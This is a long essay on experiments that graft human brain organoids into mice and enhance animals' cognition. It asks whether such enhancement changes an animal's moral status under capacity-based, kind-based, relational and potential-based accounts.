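Human neurons develop far more slowly than rodent neurons, so in earlier experiments the animal's own cells had made most of the connections before the human cells started. In September 2026, Pașca's laboratory reported in a *Nature* paper by Kaganovsky and colleagues that it had avoided this problem by removing the competing animal cells.

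Cottier (2026), in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*, describes how scientists deleted a gene in mouse embryos that controls the formation of the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus. The mice, which the scientists call "apallial" because they lack the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, were born with about half the normal brain volume. A few days after birth, the scientists gave each mouse four human organoids of about 100,000 neurons apiece. Within months the human cells had multiplied to about four million and sent fibers as far as the spinal column. The team calls the resulting mice "xenocortical".

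Farahany and Seth (2026), in *Xenocortical mice*, report that three months after the transplant, human tissue made up 91.9% of the combined cortical volume in the seven animals measured. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the researchers removed some 14 million mouse neurons and added around 4 million human ones. The cortex is therefore almost all human by volume, but the human neurons number less than a third of the mouse neurons removed, and everything below the cortex is still mouse tissue.

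The team compared ordinary, apallial and xenocortical mice. The apallial mice got around surprisingly well but did badly on memory tasks. In the Y maze, the ordinary and xenocortical mice did better than chance, but the apallial mice did not. The xenocortical mice were also better than the apallial mice at interacting with other mice, according to NPR.

The xenocortical mice still fell short of ordinary mice on some tests. They had trouble with trace conditioning, but so did the apallial mice, so Farahany and Seth suggest that the cause may be the missing mouse cortex rather than the human tissue. The xenocortical mice also explored open spaces differently from ordinary mice. They spent less time in the center of a dark chamber than either of the other groups, which researchers usually read as a sign of anxiety. Since the apallial mice did not do this, the missing cortex alone cannot explain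 it, and the graft or its effects may have made the xenocortical mice more anxious. When deprived of oxygen, they developed walking problems that the other two groups did not, which is why Pașca thinks they could serve as a model for cerebral palsy.

Such a mouse remembers better than it would have without the graft, so it counts as enhanced. But that comparison is with a mouse whose cortex scientists had deliberately prevented from forming. It does at best as well as an ordinary mouse on one memory test and worse on another. Farahany and Seth conclude that nothing measured so far suggests any human-like capacity, or any function that ordinary mice lack. Farahany was an unpaid member of the project's outside advisory board, so she knew the project well but was not a detached observer.

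It is also unclear how much the human neurons contribute. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, says that the team has documented the integration well at the level of cells and anatomy "but not functionally". Fibers run both ways between graft and mouse, which is necessary for the two to work together but does not prove that they do. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research doubts that anyone can yet tell whether the hybrid reproduces real properties of the human brain or only resembles it superficially. Alysson Muotri, a geneticist in San Diego, told Cottier that the human neurons' activity is hard to separate from that of the mouse neurons. The Y maze result still shows that the graft helped somehow.

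The graft's activity looks immature. Waves cross all of it in about a tenth of a second, much like those recorded in human cortical tissue midway through gestation, whereas an ordinary waking mouse has complex, desynchronized activity. Most current theories hold that consciousness in mammals depends on the cortex, and Farahany and Seth think that on those theories a xenocortical mouse may well have no conscious experience at this stage. Other theories allow that deeper brain structures are enough for basic experience, in which case the mouse may still feel things. On present evidence, replacing a mouse's cortex with an immature human one is at least as likely to leave it with less of a mind as to give it too much of one, which has been the public worry.

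That could change as the tissue matures. The grafts contain cells that resemble von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that rodents lack and that some scientists link to social and emotional life in apes, elephants and whales. Pașca told NPR that the human cells fail to form layers because they "don't know where up and down really is". The team stopped the experiment 177 days after the organoids began to develop, which Farahany said was meant to end it before any markers of consciousness might emerge. The results therefore provide little evidence about what an older graft would do.

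### Better memory and self-consciousness

Even if the gains were larger and all of them held up, they would be weak evidence about whether an animal is aware of itself. To swim straight to a platform, a mouse must have kept information about where the platform is, but it does not need the thought that it found the platform yesterday. Freezing in a chamber requires even less cognition.

Lee's review lists several mice whose better memory comes from changes in a set of proteins that control which genes a neuron switches on during learning. It also describes how changing related proteins in a marine snail, *Aplysia*, makes it easier to strengthen the connections between its neurons for the long term. Few people would say that this change moves the snail closer to self-consciousness, so a better score in a mouse with the same sort of change is weak evidence that the mouse has moved closer to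 it.

Delayed matching is harder to dismiss, because the monkey has to remember a picture it can no longer see. But to count as a person in the technical sense, it would have to reflect on its own thoughts, for example by noticing that it was unsure of its memory, and a higher matching score does not show that. Trace conditioning has a more direct link to consciousness, since some scientists treat learning across a gap in time as a sign that an animal is conscious. By this they mean only that the animal has experiences, which is much less than being aware of itself. Farahany and Seth also point out that no single test is reliable across species, since the only gold standard is a human's spoken report.

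The tests can also miss a real gain. They were designed for ordinary rodents, so an animal with an unusual new ability might do no better on them than its littermates. Farahany and Seth therefore want batteries of tests repeated as a graft matures. They also suggest looking for distinctively human abilities. One candidate is sensitivity to geometric regularities such as right angles and symmetry, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have argued is unusually strong in people. If a mouse with human tissue picked out these patterns and its littermates did not, that would be far more surprising than a quick swim to a platform. But the mouse would first need a visual cortex organized well enough to see them, and present grafts do not even have layers.

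## Does moral status depend on an individual's own capacities?

Suppose a laboratory gives a rhesus monkey a much better memory than any laboratory has yet produced. The monkey remembers for months which keeper handled it roughly, and it saves part of its evening food because it has learned that none comes the next morning. But it does not reflect on its own thoughts, so it isn't a person in the technical sense. The laboratory plans to perform a painful procedure on it, keep it in a cage for years, and then kill it painlessly. Does the enhancement give the monkey a stronger claim against the pain, the confinement or the killing?

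On a capacity-based account, an individual's moral status depends on what that individual can feel, think or do. Philosophers disagree about which capacities count. Clarke and Savulescu list several that writers have tied to full moral status, including the ability to will (Warren Quinn), self-consciousness (Lynne Rudder Baker), the capacity to care (Agnieszka Jaworska) and the capacity to take part in communal relationships (Thaddeus Metz). Philosophers who agree on the capacity can still disagree about its effect. A better mind might enlarge a being's interests, give it new rights, or make everything that happens to it count for more.

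### Equal weight for like interests

Peter Singer's position is the simplest. The argument runs:

1. Any being that can suffer or enjoy itself has interests.
2. Like interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
3. So the monkey's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human.

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan calls this kind of view "unitarianism" because it includes only one moral status, which people and animals share. Unitarians need not be utilitarians like Singer, who aim for the greatest total well-being. A unitarian who believes in rights would give monkeys the same basic rights as people. Unitarians also don't have to treat everyone identically, since a monkey and a human usually have different things at stake.

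On Singer's view, enhancing a monkey gives it no new status, because its pain already had full weight. But enhancement may change how much it stands to suffer or lose. A monkey that remembers a rough keeper can dread him, and a cage may be worse for an animal that anticipates the future. Clarke and Savulescu note that Singer also stresses planning for the future when he discusses full moral status, so the monkey's ability to plan could strengthen the case against killing it.

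The premise that like interests deserve equal weight is hard to fault when two pains last equally long and feel equally bad, since it is not obvious why the sufferer's intelligence should matter. But some animals can enjoy and suffer more than some severely impaired humans can, and the premise implies that the interests of those animals should then come first. Singer accepts this consequence, though many people reject it.

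Judging when two pains are alike is also hard. McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, points out that pain usually spreads further through a person's life, through anticipation, worry about what it means, and lasting psychological scars. But Judith Jarvis Thomson observed that an adult human can think past the pain to what comes after it. The monkey's better memory might make its pain worse, because it dreads the needle, or easier to bear, because it has learned that the pain is over by evening.

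Unitarians give equal weight to like interests, but they need a further theory to determine how strong an interest in staying alive is.

### Ties to the future

An obvious theory is that death is bad in proportion to the good life it takes away. But then the worst time to die would be immediately after coming into existence, when the most life lies ahead. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, rejects this theory, because it would make death at 28 weeks after conception worse for a fetus than death is for a teenager. His alternative, the time-relative account of interests, rests on an idea of the philosopher Derek Parfit:

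1. What makes it rational to care about one's own future is a set of ties to it, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character that carry over, and not the bare fact that the future individual will be oneself.
2. These ties come in degrees.
3. So the strength of a present interest in some future good depends both on the size of the good and on the strength of the ties to the time when it would come.
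4. Killing or confining a being is worse for it, other things being equal, the stronger the interests that this frustrates.

Parfit's argument for the first premise is a thought experiment. A surgeon transplants each half of a dying man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up, each with his memories and character. They are two different people, so they cannot both be him, and Parfit concludes that the man has ceased to exist. But this seems nothing like an ordinary death, because nearly everything he had reason to care about has continued. The case is strange, and it will persuade only readers who share that reaction. The comparison between the fetus and the teenager supports the premise better, because it involves deaths that actually happen and most people respond to it in the same way.

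Some invented numbers make the monkey example easier to follow. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan says only that the strength of an interest is a function of the two variables, and multiplying them is the simplest way to illustrate this. Suppose the monkey has ten good years ahead, and its ties to those years are measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Before the improvement its ties average 0.2, so its interest in not being killed is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Afterwards they average 0.5, so the interest is 10 × 0.5 = 5. A person with 40 good years ahead and ties of 0.9 would have an interest of 36. The improvement makes the monkey's interest two and a half times as strong, but it is still about a seventh of the person's.

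The same reasoning applies to any future good the monkey might lose. If a cage took away half the good in each of those ten years, the monkey's interest in avoiding the cage would rise from 5 × 0.2 = 1 to 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

A single figure for the ties is a simplification, because ties normally weaken with time and the next year should count for more than the tenth. The improvement might also change how good the years are. Life in the cage might be so much worse for a monkey with memories and expectations that its ten years would be worth only four good ones. Its interest in survival would then be 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as before the improvement. A laboratory could therefore weaken an animal's claim to life by making its life bad, but a bad life is a better reason to improve the cage than to kill the monkey.

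No one has shown that a real monkey has made a jump like the one from 0.2 to 0.5. The MCPH1 monkeys did better on a test of short-term memory, but remembering a picture briefly does almost nothing to connect one year of a life to the next. Lasting memories and plans would matter far more.

Stronger psychological ties over time do not give the monkey a stronger claim against the same kind of pain. These ties connect the monkey at one time to itself at another, so they are irrelevant to pain it feels now. They also seem to matter less for future pain than for future benefits. McMahan imagines that his brain stays conscious while someone erases all his memories, beliefs and desires, and that torture will begin immediately afterwards. He thinks it would still be rational for him to fear the torture, though he would have much less reason, if any, to look forward to a benefit. If that is right,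 an animal with a poor memory is entitled to nearly as much protection from suffering as one with a good memory.

Weak ties have an awkward consequence for medical care. Suppose the unimproved monkey will die painlessly unless it has an operation whose pain counts as 3. Its interest in the ten years it would gain is only 2, so the operation is against its present interest. Yet most people would say that a vet who gave an animal ten good years this way had done it a favor. A defender could reply that 0.2 underrates the monkey's ties, or could accept the result, but neither reply is fully satisfying. In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011), Elizabeth Harman argues against the wider belief that there are strong reasons against causing animals pain but not against killing them in their prime. McMahan's account can be used to defend this belief, but she argues that the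 defense fails.

The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that interests of this sort change over a lifetime, so serving a person's interests at 30 could frustrate her interests at 90. McMahan accepts this. He cites Parfit's example of an idealistic young Russian who expects to inherit estates, fears that his values will decay, and signs a document giving the land away so that he cannot keep it when he is older. Many readers have not considered the young man irrational.

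### From a capacity to a right

An interest can be outweighed by others, so an experiment that saves enough human lives will outweigh a monkey's claim to life. People usually think their own protection is stronger, and that nobody may kill them for research, however useful the results. Arnason explains this protection as a right that arises from an interest, which in turn arises from a specific capacity.

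| Capacity | Interest | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling pleasure and pain | Not suffering | Not to be wrongfully harmed |
| Awareness of oneself as a subject with a past and a future | Living on | Life |
| Awareness of one's physical and social position and life story, with plans for the future | Not being coerced or constrained | Freedom |
| Awareness of one's body and valuing its integrity | Keeping the body intact | Physical integrity |
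| Reflecting on one's thoughts and reasons | Making one's own decisions | Respect for autonomy |

Every capacity in the table except the first is an aspect of personhood, which Arnason treats as a threshold that a being either reaches or does not. Sentient animals below that threshold have a right not to be wrongfully harmed, but no right to life, freedom or bodily integrity.

The improved monkey is below the threshold, so on this account it has the same rights as before. Caging the monkey wrongs it only if the cage makes it suffer. Killing it painlessly violates none of its rights, although someone's bond with the monkey might be a reason against doing it. If the monkey became a person, it would gain all the rights at once, and researchers could no longer use it in any experiment they could not carry out on a human. Arnason remarks that giving research animals self-consciousness would in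 that sense defeat its purpose.

The chain improves on the claim that intelligence gives status, because it shows what each capacity is supposed to contribute. Its weakest link is between capacities and interests. Arnason says that being aware of oneself through time is both necessary and sufficient for making plans and projects. But the monkey saves food for the morning. Either it has a trace of that awareness, in which case a right to life may follow, or it plans in some lesser sense. Arnason would presumably say the latter, which is a fair answer for a habit learned from hungry mornings. The answer becomes less convincing as the planning becomes more flexible.

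An interest in freedom need not depend on knowing one's social position, either. A monkey that has lived placidly in a small cage since birth might not suffer at all, yet it could be missing most of what makes a monkey's life good. On McMahan's account it loses a great deal, while on Arnason's it has no complaint because its only interest is in not suffering. Killing raises the same problem. A sentient animal can lose good years even if it has no idea that they are coming, and the view that this loss gives it no claim needs further argument.

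Arnason admits that no logical rule leads from a capacity to a morally relevant interest. He is not entirely satisfied with short answers, such as that the connection is self-evident or that morality just is taking such interests into account, and he leaves the full answer to a complete theory of value or rights.

He also allows that the right against harm gets stronger as sentience gets richer, so an animal that is strongly aware of its pain, as part of an integrated experience, has a stronger claim than one that barely feels it. An enhancement that deepened the monkey's experience would therefore strengthen one of its rights without making it a person. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that nothing short of personhood affects an animal's moral status.

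### Counting for more

Shelly Kagan takes degrees much further. His argument in *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, as he summarizes it, has two premises:

1. The features that give beings moral standing come in degrees, and some beings have more of them than others.
2. Unless something special prevents it, those who have more of these features count for more.

It follows that people have a higher status than animals and that some animals have a higher status than others. Kagan (2016), in *2016 Annual Uehiro Lecture 2*, applies this to the significance of their lives, what is good and bad for them, and their rights. Unlike the other three accounts, his view makes the same pain matter more in a being with higher status. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the improvement raises the weight of a monkey's interests from 0.4 to 0.5. A pain of 10 units would now count as 5 instead of 4,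 though the monkey feels the same pain as before.

In practice, Kagan does not expect every small gain to move an animal up. He thinks that moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and limited motivation, which he calls practical realism. Nobody can measure the mind of each animal they meet, so good rules would have perhaps half a dozen levels at most and would normally sort animals by species or larger group. He offers a rough example, which he stresses is only illustrative:

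- great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

A pigeon would belong in the same group as fish, and steering it would not change that. Exceptional individuals can still change groups. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a "supervitamin" and starts to discuss its plans for next summer. Though still a dog, it should have the same status as people. A snake with the mind of a cat should also move up. The improved monkey would therefore rise only if its abilities were clearly beyond those of its group, and a better score on a matching task would not be enough.

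The four accounts give the monkey these changes in its claims:

| | The same pain | Years in a cage | Painless killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | None | Stronger if it would suffer or miss more | Stronger if it has wants about its future |
| McMahan | Little or none | Stronger | Stronger |
| Arnason | None | None, unless it would suffer more | None |
| Kagan | Stronger if it rises a level | Stronger if it rises a level | Stronger if it rises a level |

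In *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, Allegri (2021) argues that the choice between a single moral status and a hierarchy of statuses matters less in practice than it seems to, and proposes equal consideration of interests as a compromise. The argument is largely right about killing and confinement, since a unitarian can agree that a more capable animal usually has more to lose. It is less convincing about pain. On Singer's view, a laboratory choosing which of two monkeys to put through the same painful procedure could ignore their intelligence, but on Kagan's it might have to spare the more intelligent one.

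### Why have a threshold?

Memory, planning and self-awareness all come in degrees, so it seems odd that what others owe a being should change sharply at some level of mental capacity. The best argument for such a threshold concerns humans. McMahan imagines two soldiers who enter a village. One wantonly kills a 20-year-old, and the other kills a 90-year-old with only weeks to live. The young victim loses much more, yet the two killings seem equally wrong. The harm to the victims cannot explain this, so McMahan proposed that beings above a certain level of mental capacity are owed respect, and that killing them is wrong mainly because it violates that respect. Below that level, the wrongness of killing depends on the harm to the victim. The philosopher Robert Nozick had sketched a similar view under the label "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people".

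Without a threshold, the time-relative account would make killing the old villager a minor wrong. With one, the account can allow a monkey's life to be traded against other interests but rule out such trades with people's lives. Something like this threshold probably explains why people think differently about death and pain. McMahan finds it plausible that no number of stray dogs should be saved over one old man near death, but thinks only a few dogs in pain would outweigh the same pain in him.

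Minds develop gradually, so each child would have to cross the line in one small step, yet McMahan says that the line is morally a chasm. If a laboratory raised the monkey's abilities in a hundred tiny steps, researchers could permissibly kill it for a good enough cause at one step, and at the next they would owe it what they owe each other.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains why it does not help much to reply, as many do, that the threshold is merely vague, like the line between short and tall. A vague zone has edges too, and a tiny difference at an edge still separates a being whose status is unclear from one whose status is clear. Vagueness is also easier to accept when little depends on it, as when a parent tells a child to come in at dark. The paper also considers the comparison with water, which freezes at a definite temperature even though temperature is continuous.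 Natural laws explain why water freezes at that temperature, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why respect should begin at one level of ability and not slightly lower.

McMahan has revised his own account. His *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008) lists seven difficulties for it, all of which he considers powerful. One is that a line low enough to include very young children should also include some animals, such as chimpanzees, while a line high enough to exclude all animals also excludes young children. Another is that knocking someone unconscious for a year is plainly worse than doing so for a day. Death takes away the same sort of good, conscious life, so it is hard to see why the amount lost should matter for unconsciousness but not for death.

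His revision adds a middle band between beings that clearly lack self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy and beings that clearly have them. According to Clarke and Savulescu, he earlier suggested an intermediate status for human infants and "higher primates", and later considered letting status rise by degrees within the band. The improved monkey might well fall within the band, in which case an improvement short of personhood would raise its status after all. If status rises by degrees, a gradual increase replaces the single large jump, though there is still a threshold where the increase begins.

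*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a bolder solution, which keeps thresholds but allows only a moderate change in status at them. Large differences in status would then depend mainly on how far two beings are from the threshold. That suits the monkey, whose protection would grow a little with each step. But if distance along the scale matters between monkeys and humans, it should also matter between one human and another. If it doesn't matter among humans, it is unclear why it should put them so far above monkeys. The paper concludes that nobody can coherently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are greatly superior to animals, and that we must give up the belief in superiority. Few people would accept this, but the argument is stronger than the usual defenses of a threshold.

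### Do degrees rank people too?

Kagan does not need a threshold at personhood, so he directly faces a problem about ordinary adults, who differ in memory, imagination and self-control. If more of these abilities means a higher status, some ordinary adults count for less than others. McMahan illustrates this with two villagers he calls Bright and Dull. Almost everyone thinks killing Dull would be as wrong as killing Bright, and McMahan calls the opposite view "shockingly and invidiously elitist".

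One of Kagan's replies is that the differences between ordinary adults are so small, compared with the difference between a fly and a human, that people can ignore them in practice. He is mostly satisfied with this reply but recognizes that others will not be, because it still implies that some people have a slightly lower status than others.

Practical realism gives Kagan a more robust reply. If workable rules have only about six levels for everything from spiders to humans, there is room for only one level for ordinary adults, so they all have the same status. This is probably the right result, but the reason for it is less attractive, because it makes human equality depend partly on human limitations. Kagan concedes that people with greater powers of judgment might have rules with more levels, though he thinks it extremely unlikely that ordinary adults would ever occupy more than one.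 Anyone who believes that Bright and Dull are equal because of something about them will feel that this gives the wrong reason for their equality.

Severely impaired humans are a harder case. Kagan accepts that some of them would have a lower status than other people, but he softens this by giving weight to the fact that they could have been persons, an idea that belongs with arguments about potential. He does not think low status justifies mistreatment, and he calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

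A graded scale also has no obvious top, so beings with minds far better than ours could outrank us. Kagan finds this humbling but acceptable. Arnason cannot imagine a characteristic that would give a being more than full moral status. He argues that even if one existed, humans would keep the rights that their own capacities give them, so a superior being could not be justified in killing or exploiting people. This is an advantage of tying rights to specific capacities instead of to a place in a ranking.

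### Why should intelligence matter?

On three of the four accounts, intelligence matters very little in itself. It matters to Singer because it can change what a being suffers, enjoys or wants, to McMahan when it connects the different parts of a being's life, and to Arnason when it gives a being the self-awareness he thinks rights require. A monkey that picked the right image faster than any human, but was otherwise unchanged, would not gain moral status on any of these three accounts.

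Intelligence, or something close to it, matters more in Kagan's account, because he gives extra weight to a capable being's interests even after counting how large those interests are. A critic can object that this counts the same thing twice. If an enhanced monkey loses more by dying, that larger loss has already been counted, and it is unclear why it should then get extra weight. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* reports that Kagan bases standing partly on autonomy, meaning the ability to have preferences, choose among them and set ends. Autonomy helps explain why a better planner would have stronger rights, since there are more choices for others to respect, but it does much less to explain why an equally painful toothache should matter more in a better planner.

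*All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, rejects his premise that moral standing ultimately rests on agency. It also disputes another of his reasons for hierarchy, that unitarianism would demand too much of people. Kagan's wider defense is that views without a hierarchy lead to conclusions that are even harder to accept. This may be true of killing, since most people think a person's life counts for far more than a mouse's. But McMahan's account explains much of that difference without a multiplier, so the main test between the two accounts is pain. On pain, Singer's premise seems more secure.

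Some philosophers doubt that the usual intellectual capacities matter even indirectly. Clarke and Savulescu mention Joshua Shepherd, who argues that self-consciousness has no moral significance. On Jaworska's view, the important question would be whether the monkey cares about anything or anyone, and a better memory would matter only if it helped the monkey to care.

Arnason comes close to a similar view when he considers an artificial system that is self-conscious but has no feelings. It might have goals, but it would feel no pleasure or boredom and would have no psychological interest in reaching its goals or in continuing to exist. He suspects that such a being could not value anything, and that some capacity for feeling may be necessary for any moral status.

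## Could species, potential or relationships decide it instead?

A newborn baby cannot reflect on its own thoughts, and some adults with severe cognitive impairments never will. If moral status depended only on what each individual can do, these people would have less of it than other humans, and perhaps no more than a clever monkey. Almost nobody accepts that, so many philosophers have looked for a basis outside the individual's present mind, such as the kind of creature it is, what it could become or could have been, or its ties to other people. They developed these views mostly with ordinary humans and animals in mind. Enhanced animals are a hard test for these views because a laboratory could in principle give an animal a mind that its species lacks and potential that it did not have at birth.

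### The argument from marginal cases

Philosophers call the underlying problem the argument from marginal cases. (Many people dislike the name, and DeGrazia writes of "nonparadigm humans" instead.) It runs:

1. Suppose that some mental capacity, such as self-consciousness, gives humans a higher moral status than animals.
2. Some humans lack this capacity, or have no more of it than some animals do.
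3. So either those humans do not have the higher status, or some animals have it too, or the capacity is not what gives it.

Singer uses the argument to raise the standing of animals. Clarke and Savulescu point out that if animals with minds like an infant's had full moral status, people would have to treat them far better than they do now, which many would be unwilling to do.

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley argues that a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time and believes that it is such a self. Newborns fail this test, so he concludes that killing them is usually permissible when there is good reason for it, and suggests a cutoff such as a week after birth. He is more troubled by the possibility that some adult animals pass the test, which would mean that our ordinary treatment of them includes murder.

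Most people want the third option, and they need it most for humans who have never been persons and cannot become persons. DeGrazia calls this the hardest case. A healthy baby, by contrast, will become a person, and someone in a temporary coma has been one and will be one again.

### Belonging to a rational kind

In a 1986 defense of animal research, the American philosopher Carl Cohen argued that rights exist only among beings who can make moral claims on one another. He applied the requirement of moral judgment to kinds of being, not to each individual. In his view, humans are the kind of being that can make moral judgments, and a person who cannot make them because of a disability still belongs to that kind. An animal does not, he argued, however clever it is.

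T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar position from a general theory of right and wrong. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This sort of morality applies between beings who can weigh reasons, but Scanlon extends it to any being whose kind normally can. He also thinks that being born to humans is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans, whatever their abilities.

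*Species and Cognitive Enhancement* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2010) presents a puzzle that shows why thinking in terms of kinds is appealing. Moe, a fairly intelligent monkey, and Hugh, a human with a severe cognitive impairment, have exactly the same thoughts, feelings and experiences. A treatment could turn only one of them into a rational person, and either would be equally happy afterwards. Most people would give it to Hugh. He seems to be missing something he should have had, so the treatment would cure him but only improve Moe.

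The blog post's author, who thinks we should be indifferent between the two, considers three ways to justify the preference:

- Hugh's capacity for reason might be damaged, while Moe never had one. But we can suppose that Hugh's brain is as small as Moe's and just as hard to improve.
- Hugh's DNA might once have been easier to adjust so as to produce a rational being. This is a remote fact about his origins, and hardly a difference between the two minds.
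- Hugh might be rational in his essential nature, however little of it shows. The author finds this metaphysics hard to swallow, and suggests that it is the mistake that makes people favor Hugh.

A commenter gave a better defense, arguing that a human and a monkey cannot be alike in every relevant respect, since belonging to a species is partly a matter of how an individual developed. Two creatures with identical minds today may be living very different lives, and one of those lives may have gone wrong. This is plausible, but it concerns who is badly off, so while it might justify treating Hugh first, it doesn't show that his pain matters more than Moe's or that killing him would be worse.

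Clarke and Savulescu object that if full moral status comes from abilities that ordinary adults have, it is unclear why individuals who lack those abilities should have that status merely because others of their species have the abilities. Cohen could reply that a kind is more than a collection of similar individuals, just as a three-legged dog still belongs to a four-legged kind. But we say this of dogs because we have an idea of what a healthy dog is like, and Cohen would need a further argument to get from what is healthy for a creature to what others owe it.

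### Superchimp

McMahan's Superchimp, the chimpanzee with the mind of a ten-year-old child, is a counterexample to the claim that only humans can have full moral status. It has chimpanzee parents and a chimpanzee body, yet it could presumably ask not to be killed. Clarke and Savulescu note that if full moral status required membership of a species whose ordinary adults are rational, Superchimp would lack the status McMahan thinks it should have.

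Defenders of the kind-based view have a good reply. They can say that belonging to a rational kind is enough for full moral status but is not necessary. Superchimp then qualifies because of its own mind, and a human infant because of its kind. Defenders concede a good deal with this reply, though, because an enhanced animal's kind can never count in its favor. A pigeon or monkey can rise in moral status only through its own capacities, as the capacity-based accounts describe.

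This changes if the enhancement is inherited. Suppose a laboratory breeds a colony of enhanced chimpanzees, and one is born with a broken copy of the altered gene and an ordinary chimpanzee's mind. If the colony is a new rational kind, this animal is an impaired member of it and has full moral status. If the colony is only a group of unusual chimpanzees, the animal is normal and has the same status as any other chimpanzee. Nothing about its mind or life could settle which is true. If the colony came to outnumber the wild population, a view that defined "kind" by what is typical of the species would imply that every wild chimpanzee had full moral status, even though none of them had changed.

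A defender can avoid the second result by tying kinds to ancestry or essence rather than to averages. But the defender then has to say how many generations of altered chimpanzees make a new kind, and it would be strange for the wrongness of killing to depend on that number.

### Taking the side of humans

In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that we favor humans because they are human, without trying to find a neutral feature that makes them special. He denied that this resembles racism. When someone offers "he's white" or "she's a woman" as a reason for favorable treatment, others can ask what that has to do with it, and there is no good answer. But Williams thought that "it's a human being" already gives us a reason.

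He did not claim that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought we could fairly ask a human who joined them, "Which side are you on?" Such loyalty seems respectable in other settings, since we don't expect a mother to prove that her child is more valuable than the neighbor's.

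Savulescu answers that "it's a human being" sounds like a reason to us because we are human, just as "he's white" may sound like a reason to a white supremacist. Andrew Fenton and Letitia Meynell make a related complaint about research on part-human animals in *The lure of human-animal chimera research* (2017). They argue that an ethics that ranks the interests of all other creatures below similar human interests cannot be called fair. They propose judging animals by what they can feel and think, and give whales and dolphins as examples. Few people who want whales and dolphins protected give their kinship with us as the reason.

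Even if Williams is right that loyalty permits us to save our own side first, this does not show that Superchimp matters less for its own sake. A human might save a child from a fire rather than Superchimp out of loyalty, but a mother's devotion to her own child does not show that the neighbor's child has a lower moral status. Superchimp could also be loyal to a side of its own, and nothing in Williams's argument implies that ours is the right one.

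The philosopher Eva Kittay bases status on relationships, drawing on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive impairments. She objects to listing what people like Sesha lack and then looking for an animal that lacks the same things, partly because such lists leave out most of what Sesha does, such as enjoying music and giving affection. Kittay, who describes every human as "some mother's child", also compares being human to belonging to a family. A child doesn't earn her place in a family by her abilities, and that place gives her claims on others.

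This doesn't mean that someone loses moral status when nobody loves them. An abandoned baby is still somebody's child, and everyone ought to recognize that. The family comparison explains the strong duties of parents and carers better than any list of capacities does. It is less clear that it limits those duties to humans. Superchimp is some mother's child too, and a keeper who has raised it from birth has a role close to a parent's. If the mother has to be human, the argument assumes that species matters, so it can't establish that.

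Relationships are also an unreliable protection for working animals. If status depended on actual ties, a rescue rat with a fond handler would have more of it than an equally intelligent warehouse rat with no such tie. The people who could form ties with an animal are often the ones who profit from it, and an account of status shouldn't let them lower the animal's status by keeping their distance.

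### Tooley's kitten

Potential seems a more promising basis, since it belongs to the individual. A human fetus has no more of a mental life than a kitten, but left to develop it will become a person, and many opponents of abortion think this potential gives it a right to life now. Tooley designed an example with an enhanced animal to show that it does not.

Imagine a chemical that, injected into a kitten's brain, makes it grow into a cat with the mind of an adult human, able to think and use language. Tooley grants that such a cat would have as much right to life as we do. He then argues:

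1. It would not be seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected and kill it. The mere existence of the chemical does not make killing kittens any worse than it is now.
2. Stopping a process before it reaches its result is morally no different from deliberately not starting it, if the motive is the same and either choice takes little effort.
3. So if somebody injects a kitten by accident, it is not seriously wrong to neutralize the chemical, or to kill the kitten, before it has developed the mind of a person.
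4. The injected kitten and the human fetus have the same potential. The fetus has had it for longer, but that is irrelevant.
5. So if killing a fetus is seriously wrong, its potential can't be the reason.

Tooley calls the second step the moral symmetry principle, and the argument depends mostly on it. He defends it with two stories. In one, Jones wants Smith dead and shoots him. In the other, Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith, is delighted that he won't have to do it himself, and doesn't warn him. Tooley thinks Jones behaves equally badly in both. He argues that we usually judge killing more harshly than letting die because killers usually have worse motives and because saving people can take a lot of effort.

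Many people will still feel a difference between withholding a benefit and taking it away. A foundation does not wrong a student by giving her no scholarship, but it may well wrong her by cancelling one it has already awarded. The injected kitten is more like the student whose scholarship is cancelled. On McMahan's account, however, the kitten has only a weak present interest in becoming that cat. But a human newborn's interest in its future is also weak on that account, which brings back the problem that potential was supposed to solve.

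Christopher Kaczor, a philosopher who opposes abortion, rejects the symmetry principle too. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), he also argues that the kitten example fails because the objection to abortion never had to rest on potential. In his view, a fetus is already a person because it has the basic endowment of a rational being, which again makes moral status depend on the kind of being something is. Other opponents of abortion still appeal to potential, but only the potential for healthy development. They can say that becoming a person is part of healthy development for a human but not for a cat. This works well for ordinary kittens. Whether it works for injected ones depends on whether an injection can change what counts as healthy for a cat, and it is hard to see how biology could answer that.

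A third reply distinguishes potential that is intrinsic to a being from potential that comes from outside. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan argues that this distinction is only a matter of degree. For example, a baby born without a working thyroid gland needs outside hormone treatment to develop a normal mind, but nobody thinks it has less potential in any sense that matters. The distinction also doesn't help with an animal that has already been altered, because a monkey embryo with an inserted gene carries its new potential in every cell almost from the beginning of its life, much as a human embryo does.

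Clarke and Savulescu add that appeals to potential are hard to limit, because an egg and a sperm together could also become an adult human.

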